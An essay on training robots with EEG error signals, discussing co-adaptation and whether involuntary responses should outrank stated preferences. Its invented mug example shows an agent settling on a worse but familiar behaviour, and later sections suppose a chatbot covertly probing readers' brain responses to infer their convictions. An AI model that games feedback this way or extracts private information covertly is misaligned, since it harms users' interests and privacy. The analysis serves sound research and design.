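Co-adaptation becomes a problem when the person is used to the worse of two behaviours. This example uses invented numbers to show how that could happen.

A robot brings its owner a mug of tea. Sometimes it turns the handle towards her (behaviour A), which is worth 1 to her. Other times it keeps the handle on its own side, so she has to grip the hot mug (behaviour B), which is worth 0.6. So far, it has done A 20% of the time and B 80%, and she expects each with that probability. Her expected value is therefore 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.68.

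Suppose her response follows the model introduced earlier, with equal weights on surprise and disappointment:

- A has a surprise of 1.61 and no disappointment, so the response is 1.61.
- B has a surprise of 0.22 and a disappointment of 0.08, so the response is 0.30.

An agent that avoids the response will choose B. The owner will then see A even less often, so A will surprise her even more. Under the learning rule from the discussion of repetition, ten Bs in a row would lower the probability she gives to A from 0.20 to 0.07. Her response would then be about 2.7 to A and about 0.1 to B.

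A produces the weaker response only if disappointment has enough weight to make up for the difference in surprise. At the start, that difference is 1.39 and the disappointment is 0.08, so disappointment would have to weigh about 17 times as much as surprise. The table shows how the required weight depends on how often she expects A.

| Expected share of A | Response to A | Response to B | Weight of disappointment, relative to surprise, at which A wins |
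|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.89 | Anything above 0 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.67 | More than 2.5 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.30 | More than 17 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.15 | More than 55 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.07 | More than 147 |

The agent favours whatever behaviour the owner is used to, whether good or bad. If it had started with A on 80% of handovers, it would have stayed with A. Its final behaviour could therefore depend on an arbitrary factory setting.

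An agent that planned further ahead would not do any better. Once the owner fully expects B, it causes neither surprise nor disappointment, and the same would be true of A. Both habits earn the same reward in the long run, so switching would bring no later gain to offset the strong responses it causes.

The failure depends on how much of the response reflects surprise. If a decoder could isolate the signed reward prediction error, A would score +0.32 and B −0.08, and the agent would choose A. If the response tracked only goal errors, neither behaviour would trigger it, because both deliver the tea, and the agent would learn nothing about handles. Laboratory evidence suggests that the response mixes these signals and that the mixture varies between tasks, so it's hard to say how often the failure would occur with real ErrPs.

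None of the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed tested for it directly. A test would need live EEG, an agent that keeps learning, and a better behaviour that starts out rare. The gaze game had the first two but lacked a better behaviour for the agent to learn.

The gesture experiment came closer with one volunteer, whose robot had no prior training. The robot presumably chose the right movement only about a third of the time at first, but it still learned. This is some evidence that a signal can favour good behaviour even when that behaviour is uncommon. But a wrong movement broke the volunteer's own rule, whereas the robot with the mug does what its owner asked either way.

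### Influencing expectations and preferences

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents whose actions can change the preferences they are trained on. Most training methods assume that preferences are fixed. Carroll and colleagues show that when preferences can change, these methods can reward an agent for changing them in ways people would not want. They compare eight definitions of what an agent should aim for when preferences change, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious.

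The mug example is simpler because the owner prefers to have the handle from the first day to the last, so there is no puzzle about which of her preferences the robot should follow. The robot changes only what she expects, and that is enough to change its reward.

The puzzle would arise if, after a year of B, she had learned to hold the mug by its rim and come to like it. Her earlier and later preferences would then conflict, and the robot's training would have helped produce the later one.

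The agent doesn't have to plan to influence anyone in either case. In the example, it only compares two responses and picks the behaviour with the weaker response.

Predictability can also conflict with legibility, another quality that makes a robot easy to work with. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes the two, which people often confuse. A predictable movement is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. A legible movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. If two mugs stand side by side, the predictable way to reach for the left one is in a straight line. But a path that first swings out to the left is more legible, because it shows sooner which mug the robot will pick up.

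An agent that learned from people's surprise at each movement would probably settle on the straight line. The gaze game rewarded legibility instead, because the decoder analysed the response to the robot's answer, after the person had tried to infer the robot's goal. An engineer who wants a legible robot therefore has to choose carefully which event to measure the response to.

### When people want predictability

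One reply is that people often want machines to be predictable, so an agent that avoids surprising them gives them something they value. Someone who works next to a robot arm needs to know where it will be. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a study in which people moved a robot arm by hand while its control program steered it away from positions that would limit its movement. Participants preferred the control method that made the arm more predictable, and their ErrPs were weaker with it. But that method also made the arm respond faster, so they may have liked it for its speed.

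This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a reward based on surprise is worthless. But in the mug example, the owner's surprise would fade, while she would keep benefiting from the better behaviour. Suppose each unit of surprise is as bad for her as losing the full value of a good handover. If the robot switched to A for good, her surprise would add up to about 11 units under the same learning rule and then nearly stop. A is better than B by 0.4 every time, so the benefit would outweigh the surprise within 28 handovers, or two weeks at two mugs a day.

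The reply is stronger when a single surprise could do serious harm. If the owner jerks her hand away from an unexpected movement, she might spill boiling water on herself. Even then, the robot does not have to keep using B. It could tell her beforehand that it will turn the handle towards her, which would make A predictable even the first time.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to combine the brain signal with task rewards, as the Korea University studies did. A robot rewarded only for avoiding ErrPs might learn to stand still, because a person used to a motionless robot has no reason to be surprised by it. A reward for delivering the tea would prevent this, but A and B both deliver the tea, so the choice between them would still depend on the brain signal.

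Engineers can also reduce the signal's influence over time. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded five people's ErrPs as they watched simple computer games. In their main method, people watched sample games before the agent began to learn. A program inferred from the ErrPs which moves they considered good, and the agent received a reward based on these inferences in addition to the game's own. The weight on this added reward was 3·exp(−e/80) after e rounds of training, so it fell from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 rounds and 0.15 after 240. Xu and colleagues report that the feedback made training 2.25 times as fast.

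Recording the responses in advance prevents people from getting used to the agent while it trains, but also preserves whatever they expected at the beginning. If the owner already expected B, her recorded responses would still favour it. Because the weight falls, the final behaviour depends mainly on the game's own reward. This makes sense for a game, where the score defines success, but it would leave the robot with almost no reason to prefer one handover to the other. If a method ensures that the brain signal can't change which behaviour is best, the signal can't teach the agent a preference that the task reward leaves out.

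A more direct remedy is to subtract the surprise term, as in the earlier example of the detour and the collision. For the mug, this leaves 0 for A and 0.08 for B, so the agent chooses A. But this requires a very accurate estimate of what the owner expected. If the owner gave A a probability of 0.20 and the engineer estimates 0.22, the subtraction leaves about 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, and the agent goes back to choosing B.

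Ehrlich and Cheng's simulated person is a start on the model this requires, because it tracks what somebody has learned to expect from a robot. But a model that gets 30% of people's guesses wrong is unlikely to estimate their expectations to within two percentage points. Occasionally asking the person what they expect would help. It would also help if the gap between the better and worse behaviour were wider, because disappointment would then be larger relative to any error in the estimate.

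Explicit ratings avoid the need to subtract surprise, but people can't rate everything. Xu and colleagues had online workers press one key for an agent's good moves in a maze and another for its bad ones. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, they correctly labelled 74% of the good moves and 53% of the bad ones. At one move every half second, the figures fell to 56% and 22%. These figures exclude people who responded to fewer than half of the moves. Xu and colleagues conclude that ErrPs are better than manual labels, but they compared anonymous online workers with five people in a laboratory.

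A household robot would need far fewer ratings. It could ask its owner which handover she preferred, and a single answer would be enough. A strong response to A could prompt the question, and the robot would learn from her answer that the surprise had been pleasant.

Engineers could also test whether a robot learns good behaviour that its users do not expect. Some robots would start by using handover A 20% of the time and others 80%, with handover B the rest of the time. Each robot would then learn from its user's ErrPs, and at the end the users would say which handover they preferred. If nearly everyone preferred A but the robots that started mostly with B had stuck to it, those robots would have learned what was familiar instead of what people wanted. The test needs live users, because the responses in replayed recordings do not depend on what the robot has been doing. It should also include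 some robots that ignore the EEG and keep the same mixture of A and B throughout, to measure how much people's responses change through repetition alone.

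## Whether an involuntary response should outrank a considered judgment

The proposed test measures what the tea-carrying robots have learned against what users say at the end. Someone who trusts brain signals more than words could reject that standard. People misjudge themselves, say what others want to hear and invent reasons for what they did, so a response they can't control might sometimes be closer to what they value.

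Suppose a man who can't stand up unaided says he is happy for a robot to lift him out of bed, but his brain produces an ErrP every morning when the robot picks him up. Even if we knew whether the ErrPs or his words were better evidence of what he values, we would still have to decide which of them the robot should obey, and that is a question of authority. The ErrPs might reveal a fear he is too proud to mention, but he may still prefer a moment of fear to a day in bed, and that choice is his. Equally, if he tells the robot to put him down, it should do so even if his brain shows no sign of alarm and he has enjoyed being lifted every day for a year.

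### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a reason to side with judgment. A Pomona College course handout explains that Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire to smoke, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain first-order desires. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take drugs, has the second-order desire without the volition.

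Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him. When he gives in, he can say that "a force other than his own" moves him. Even if an ErrP perfectly measured desire as the reward theory defines it, a robot that acted on the signal might be serving a craving that the person wants to resist.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1999, first published in 1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis followed Frankfurt in taking valuing to be desiring to desire, and his ideal conditions were "full imaginative acquaintance", which means the person must be able to imagine properly what the thing would be like. On this view, the man's opinion of being lifted counts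 for more after a week of it than before the first attempt. Nobody can observe what he would want to want if he imagined everything fully, so an engineer has to settle for what he says once he has tried the alternatives.

Both accounts have trouble explaining why a higher-order desire should be decisive. Two questions in the Pomona handout are why we should stop at the second order and what happens if a person's second-order desires are themselves products of their upbringing. T. M. Scanlon points out that a desire could truly be part of somebody because of its role in their life, whether or not they ever adopted it. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) defend a similar view of praise and blame in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, arguing that what matters is how deep a motive goes and how well it fits the rest of the personality.

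These alternatives give little support for ranking the ErrP above a considered judgment. A response that lasts half a second is very little evidence of how deep a motive is. To learn that, an engineer would need to know what the person has chosen, said and felt over months.

### Reactions people disown

A robot that answers the door could learn from its owner's brain responses which callers to let in. Her brain might respond more strongly to unfamiliar Black callers than to White ones, much as the amygdala did in the study of White Americans, and she might consider the difference unjust. Frankfurt's account implies that the robot should then disregard the response, because she doesn't want the response to determine who gets in.

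That is surely the right answer, but the example supports Frankfurt less than it seems to. The robot should treat callers equally even if its owner approves of her reaction, because the callers are owed fair treatment. So we may be rejecting the reaction because it is bad rather than because she disowns it.

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, thinks that philosophers' examples generally have this flaw. When Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, people tend to say that the craving isn't part of her true self. But if she is repelled by heroin and wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it, people tend to say that the repulsion is part of her true self. Knobe explains this by proposing that people see whatever draws a person towards the good as part of her true self.

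In a third case, neither option is better. Sandra stays up at night reading about one university subject, but whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that she should study another. Knobe reports that most people see her unreflective urge as more truly hers.

This is a problem for anyone who defends endorsement by appealing to the true self, but less of a problem for endorsement as a rule about authority. A university would wrong Sandra by enrolling her in the first subject against her instructions, even if the urge was her own. Knobe's findings also suggest that an engineer deciding which of a user's conflicting reactions is the "real" one will tend to pick the one the engineer approves of.

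A fairer test of endorsement needs a reaction that harms nobody. Suppose a woman who is afraid of dogs wants to get over her fear, and asks a robot dog to come a little closer each day. Her brain will probably respond every time. She would do no wrong by keeping the fear, but she has decided to put up with it in order to lose it. The robot should therefore still come closer, because backing away at every ErrP would make her plan impossible.

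### What people click and what they say they want

Measurements outside neuroscience show that quick reactions and stated preferences can diverge. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter's ranking algorithm, which chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether a user would reply or linger for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

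Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the algorithm's selection left readers feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a system that learned only from engagement would have been rewarded for this selection.

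Engagement is partly deliberate, since replying to someone takes a decision, and a quick survey answer may not be a judgment the person would endorse. But the experiment shows that a signal can predict people's behaviour well enough to hold their attention and still select political material they say they would rather not see.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

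Considered preferences can therefore be biased too. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Reflection seems to have reduced the bias there but not in the political case. The comparison is tentative because the simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets, and users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

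### Huckleberry Finn's sympathy

Philosophers who think that feeling can be wiser than judgment often cite Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to report him. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to tell them the truth. He says the man is white, and concludes that he was too weak to do the right thing.

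In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) observes that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and that Huck has only a feeling against it. Bennett thinks people should expose their principles to pressure from their sympathies, an idea that never occurs to Huck. A sincere and considered judgment can still be monstrous, as in the case of Heinrich Himmler, whom Bennett also discusses. Himmler ran the Nazi concentration camps and regarded sympathy for the victims as a burden to bear for the sake of his principles.

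But Bennett does not think we should always act on sympathy. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor may feel a strong urge to keep the doctor away, but acting on it could be wrong. Principles also guide people when they are angry, depressed or self-centred and their sympathies are weak.

Huck is an awkward case for Frankfurt. He wants his conscience to move him and is ashamed when it doesn't, so on Frankfurt's account his sympathy has the same status as the addict's craving. Lewis's version handles the case better, because Huck would probably want to be moved by sympathy if he could fully imagine Jim's life as a slave, separated from his wife and children.

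In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) argues that whether Huck deserves praise for not betraying Jim depends on what his reluctance responds to. If it were like the tendency to favour animals with big eyes, he would have done the right thing only by luck. On the reading she finds more interesting, his time with Jim has given him the impression that Jim is a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. His reluctance then responds to the fact that makes betraying Jim wrong. Arpaly contrasts him with people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race appears. Their reaction is as unreflective as Huck's, so being unreflective can't be what makes a reaction trustworthy.

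James Montmarquet objects to praising Huck because Huck lacks the belief that he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) replies that everyday moral responses to other people often don't depend on such beliefs. Settling this dispute wouldn't help a robot much, because we can praise or blame Huck afterwards, but the robot has to decide at the time whether a response is worth following.

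Huck doesn't endorse his sympathy later in the episode, so its authority can't come from his actual endorsement. Arpaly's account implies that he was right to follow it because it responded to what mattered about Jim, whatever Huck came to think. This seems correct, but an engineer can apply it only after someone, not necessarily the person having the response, has reflected on what the response tracks and whether that is a good reason to act.

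Huck also had more than one immediate reaction. When Jim said he would steal his children out of slavery if he couldn't buy them, Huck was horrified. An ErrP decoder reading Huck's brain might well have detected the horror, which came from a sudden violation of what he had learned to expect, and missed the friendship that had been growing for weeks.

### Repugnance and novelty

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), first published in 1997 after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, Leon Kass gives immediate reactions more authority than Bennett does. He concedes that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, but in crucial cases he calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He argues that hardly anyone could fully justify their horror at incest or cannibalism, and that we don't distrust the horror for that reason. He puts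 human cloning in the same category, and insists that it repels people because it violates things they rightly hold dear, not because it is strange or new.

Anyone who treats an ErrP as disapproval has to rule out that it is only a response to something unfamiliar. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, raise a similar objection to Kass, who they say provides no way to distinguish repugnance at a real violation from repugnance at something unfamiliar. They quote a member of the British parliament who in 1912 found the conduct of militant campaigners for women's votes nauseating. Few conservatives today would feel the same, even if they disapproved of the damage to property. McConnell and Kennett also cite experiments in which people judged others' behaviour more harshly when they sat at a filthy desk, though they advise caution about these results.

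Neither the strength of a reaction nor how long it lasts can show that it is justified. People get used to real wrongs as well as to things that are merely new, so repugnance that fades may still have been wise. The citizens of a slave-owning town, for example, see slavery every day and feel nothing.

Kass is right that people may reasonably keep a conviction they can't fully explain. But we can say a good deal about why murder is wrong, starting with what it does to the victim, and our horror at murder fits those reasons. Kass also accepts that surgeons are right to overcome their repugnance at cutting into a body so that they can save the patient. In both cases the feeling draws attention to something that matters, and we use reasons to decide how much it matters.

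McConnell and Kennett take a more modest example from Arpaly. Emily has always believed she should do a doctorate in chemistry, but her studies make her restless and sad. She considers these feelings groundless and leaves the programme thinking she is being lazy. Later she realizes that the programme didn't suit her talents or character, and that her feelings were justified. Unlike Huck, she comes to endorse her feelings. They had also lasted too long to be only surprise at a new laboratory.

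### Explaining choices nobody made

Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose, is evidence against relying on considered judgment. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

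People noticed about 13% of these swaps at once, and only about a quarter in total, including those they said afterwards they had suspected. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

An engineer who relied on such explanations would wrongly conclude that earrings had influenced the choice. So the experiment is a good reason to be careful with the reasons people give, especially for choices between similar options that they hardly care about. It doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, or that a brain signal would have done better. The original choice was a deliberate answer, and the researchers used it to establish that the later explanation was false.

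A brain response might still help detect swaps. If a robot brought the wrong shirt and its owner accepted it but produced an ErrP, the robot could ask whether this was the shirt she had picked. The response would be some evidence of a swap, but the robot would defer to her earlier choice. The method might not catch many swaps, since Liu and colleagues found much weaker responses to cursor errors that people failed to notice.

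### An emergency stop

If a robot's arm is about to hit someone, there is no time to ask questions, so the robot should stop on the brain signal alone, provided that stopping is safe.

Stopping a robot in response to an involuntary brain signal can be worthwhile even with a poor decoder. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and the decoder raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous movements and 20% of safe ones. Over 1,000 movements, the robot will stop needlessly about 200 times and prevent 0.8 injuries on average, if stopping always prevents the injury. If an injury is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, preventing 0.8 injuries is worth 800 needless stops, far more than the 200 that occur. If an injury is only as bad as 100 needless stops, preventing 0.8 injuries is worth only 80, and the robot would do better to ignore the signal.

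These invented figures leave out some problems. The owner may switch off a robot that stops at every fifth movement. Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot is carrying someone downstairs or holding a pan of boiling water, so in those cases it should slow down or retreat to a safe position. An arm moving at one metre per second travels half a metre while a computer collects half a second of EEG. The robot therefore also needs an ordinary stop button and contact sensors, and it should never cancel a stop that someone has requested just because it detects no ErrP.

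A robot working near people should stop when it detects an involuntary response, because the response may be the only warning in time and because most people, thinking calmly beforehand, would want the robot to stop first and ask later. Whether the response reflects fear or surprise matters little, since unexpected movements near people are often dangerous. But the robot shouldn't automatically learn to avoid whatever it was doing when it stopped. It can ask about that once everyone is safe.

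### A report given under pressure

People sometimes have reasons not to tell the truth. A care-home resident may say that a robot handles her gently only because the manager who bought it is standing beside her. If her brain responds strongly every time the robot touches her, an observer may be inclined to trust that response over what she says.

Her statement does have less authority than usual, since she didn't make it freely. But that authority belongs to what she would say if she were free to speak, not to the ErrP. She might complain about the robot, or say that its cold hands surprise her but she doesn't mind. The ErrP can't show which she would say, so at most it should prompt someone with no stake in the answer to ask her in private.

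If the home ignores a real complaint, the resident will go on being handled roughly. But if it treats an ErrP as proof that she lied, it may accuse an honest woman, or expose her to the manager whose reaction she feared. So the manager should not see the reading. If nobody can ask her safely, it is better to ignore the signal and have someone inspect how the robot handles all the residents, which doesn't single her out. Regular confidential interviews would be better still, because she could speak up whether or not she had produced an ErrP.

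### An expert who senses a fault

An experienced mechanic may sense that something is wrong with an engine before she can say why. McConnell and Kennett summarize research that found experts recognize patterns quickly and make few errors, but only within their own field. In the same research, slower, reflective thinking was also important in acquiring and using expertise. A mechanic has usually spent years finding out whether her suspicions were correct, whereas Kass has no comparable way to check his repugnance.

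Her brain response to the engine's sound should prompt an inspection. If an inspection costs £200 and a missed fault costs £20,000, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%. The response doesn't have to be very reliable to raise the chance that far. But it isn't enough to conclude that the engine is faulty, because she might respond the same way to a harmless component she has never heard before.

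An engine inspector's employer could record how often her involuntary brain responses are followed by confirmed faults and how often they are followed by nothing. If the record was good, a strong response would be a reason to inspect an engine again, even after she had examined it and declared it sound. The response would then count for more than her first considered judgment, because later inspections had confirmed her earlier responses. It would no longer do so if she moved to a type of engine she didn't know.

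McConnell and Kennett describe an experiment by Dijksterhuis and van Olden that seems to favour intuition more generally. People who thought carefully about which of five artworks to choose were more likely to regret their choice than people who were distracted before choosing. But the researchers judged the choices by whether people later regretted them, so this evidence for intuition itself depends on people's later judgments.

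### A patient who cannot communicate

Some patients are awake but unable to speak or move. If a patient can't express a judgment, there is no current judgment for the brain signal to outrank, and the signal may be among the best evidence available.

Carers should first look for a way to let the patient answer deliberately. Some patients can answer with eye movements, and others can use a brain-computer interface by imagining one movement for "yes" and another for "no". Because the patient can choose which movement to imagine, the resulting brain signal has the authority of an ordinary answer. An ErrP is involuntary, so it doesn't have that authority, even if the same electrodes record both signals.

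If none of this works, ErrPs could guide small decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which music to play. Carers would have to present the options equally often and in a random order so that surprise isn't mistaken for dislike. They would also have to repeat the comparison on different days. They could test the method on preferences the family already knows. If the patient's responses don't differ between a song he loved and one he couldn't stand, they are unlikely to help with new songs.

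The ErrP shouldn't determine whether a patient's treatment continues. Choosing the wrong music does little harm, but a wrong decision about treatment could end a life that the patient wanted or prolong one that he didn't. What he said before the illness and what people close to him know about his values are much better guides, because they bear directly on whether he would want treatment. A missing ErrP is even weaker evidence here than in a healthy volunteer, because an injury could abolish the response without changing what the patient cares about.

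### Signals a person cannot withhold

People can't withhold an ErrP the way they can decline to answer a question. If a guest dislikes a meal but politely praises it, a robot that recorded her brain's response to the first mouthful could still pass on a guess about her reaction to her host. The guess might be wrong, but even if it were right, the robot would have disclosed something she was entitled to keep private.

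A machine can also be designed to elicit such information. *Cognitive and Affective Probing* (Krol, Haselager and Zander, 2020) describes systems that act to evoke a brain response, then use it to update a model of the user. The covertly steered cursor was one of these, since each move evoked responses that provided information about the participants without their knowledge. The technique can save people effort, but it also raises problems of consent and privacy, as the paper recognizes.

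A decoder's poor accuracy gives readers only limited protection. Suppose a chatbot inserts statements about euthanasia into its answers, and a decoder uses the reader's brain responses to identify their side correctly 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the majority verdict after 11 statements will be right about 99% of the time. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a decoder that confuses unfamiliar views with unwelcome ones would do so repeatedly. The chatbot could then assign high confidence to a wrong conclusion about someone's convictions, which might harm them as much as a correct one.

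In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It isn't legally binding, but it calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It also calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. The warning matters because employees can't freely agree to wear electrodes if they might lose their jobs for refusing.

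People who agree to wear electrodes should also agree to a particular use of them. A person who lets a robot use her brain responses to detect its mistakes hasn't agreed to let it infer whom she votes for or how she feels about her visitors. The decoder could run on the robot, keep no recordings and report only errors in the current task. She also needs a way to switch it off without explanation, and the robot shouldn't infer anything from when she does. Nor should it decode signals from visitors who wear electrodes for some other purpose, such as controlling a wheelchair, unless they agree too.

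A person can also agree in advance to give a reflex more authority. The man whom the robot lifts out of bed might know that he tends to say he is fine when he isn't. He could instruct the robot to pause whenever it detects an ErrP, even if he tells it at that moment to carry on. The pause would then rest on a judgment he had made calmly beforehand, much as people ask friends to take their car keys before a night out. He should be able to cancel the arrangement by saying so at any time when he isn't being lifted, and the robot should accept this even if it detects an ErrP as he speaks.
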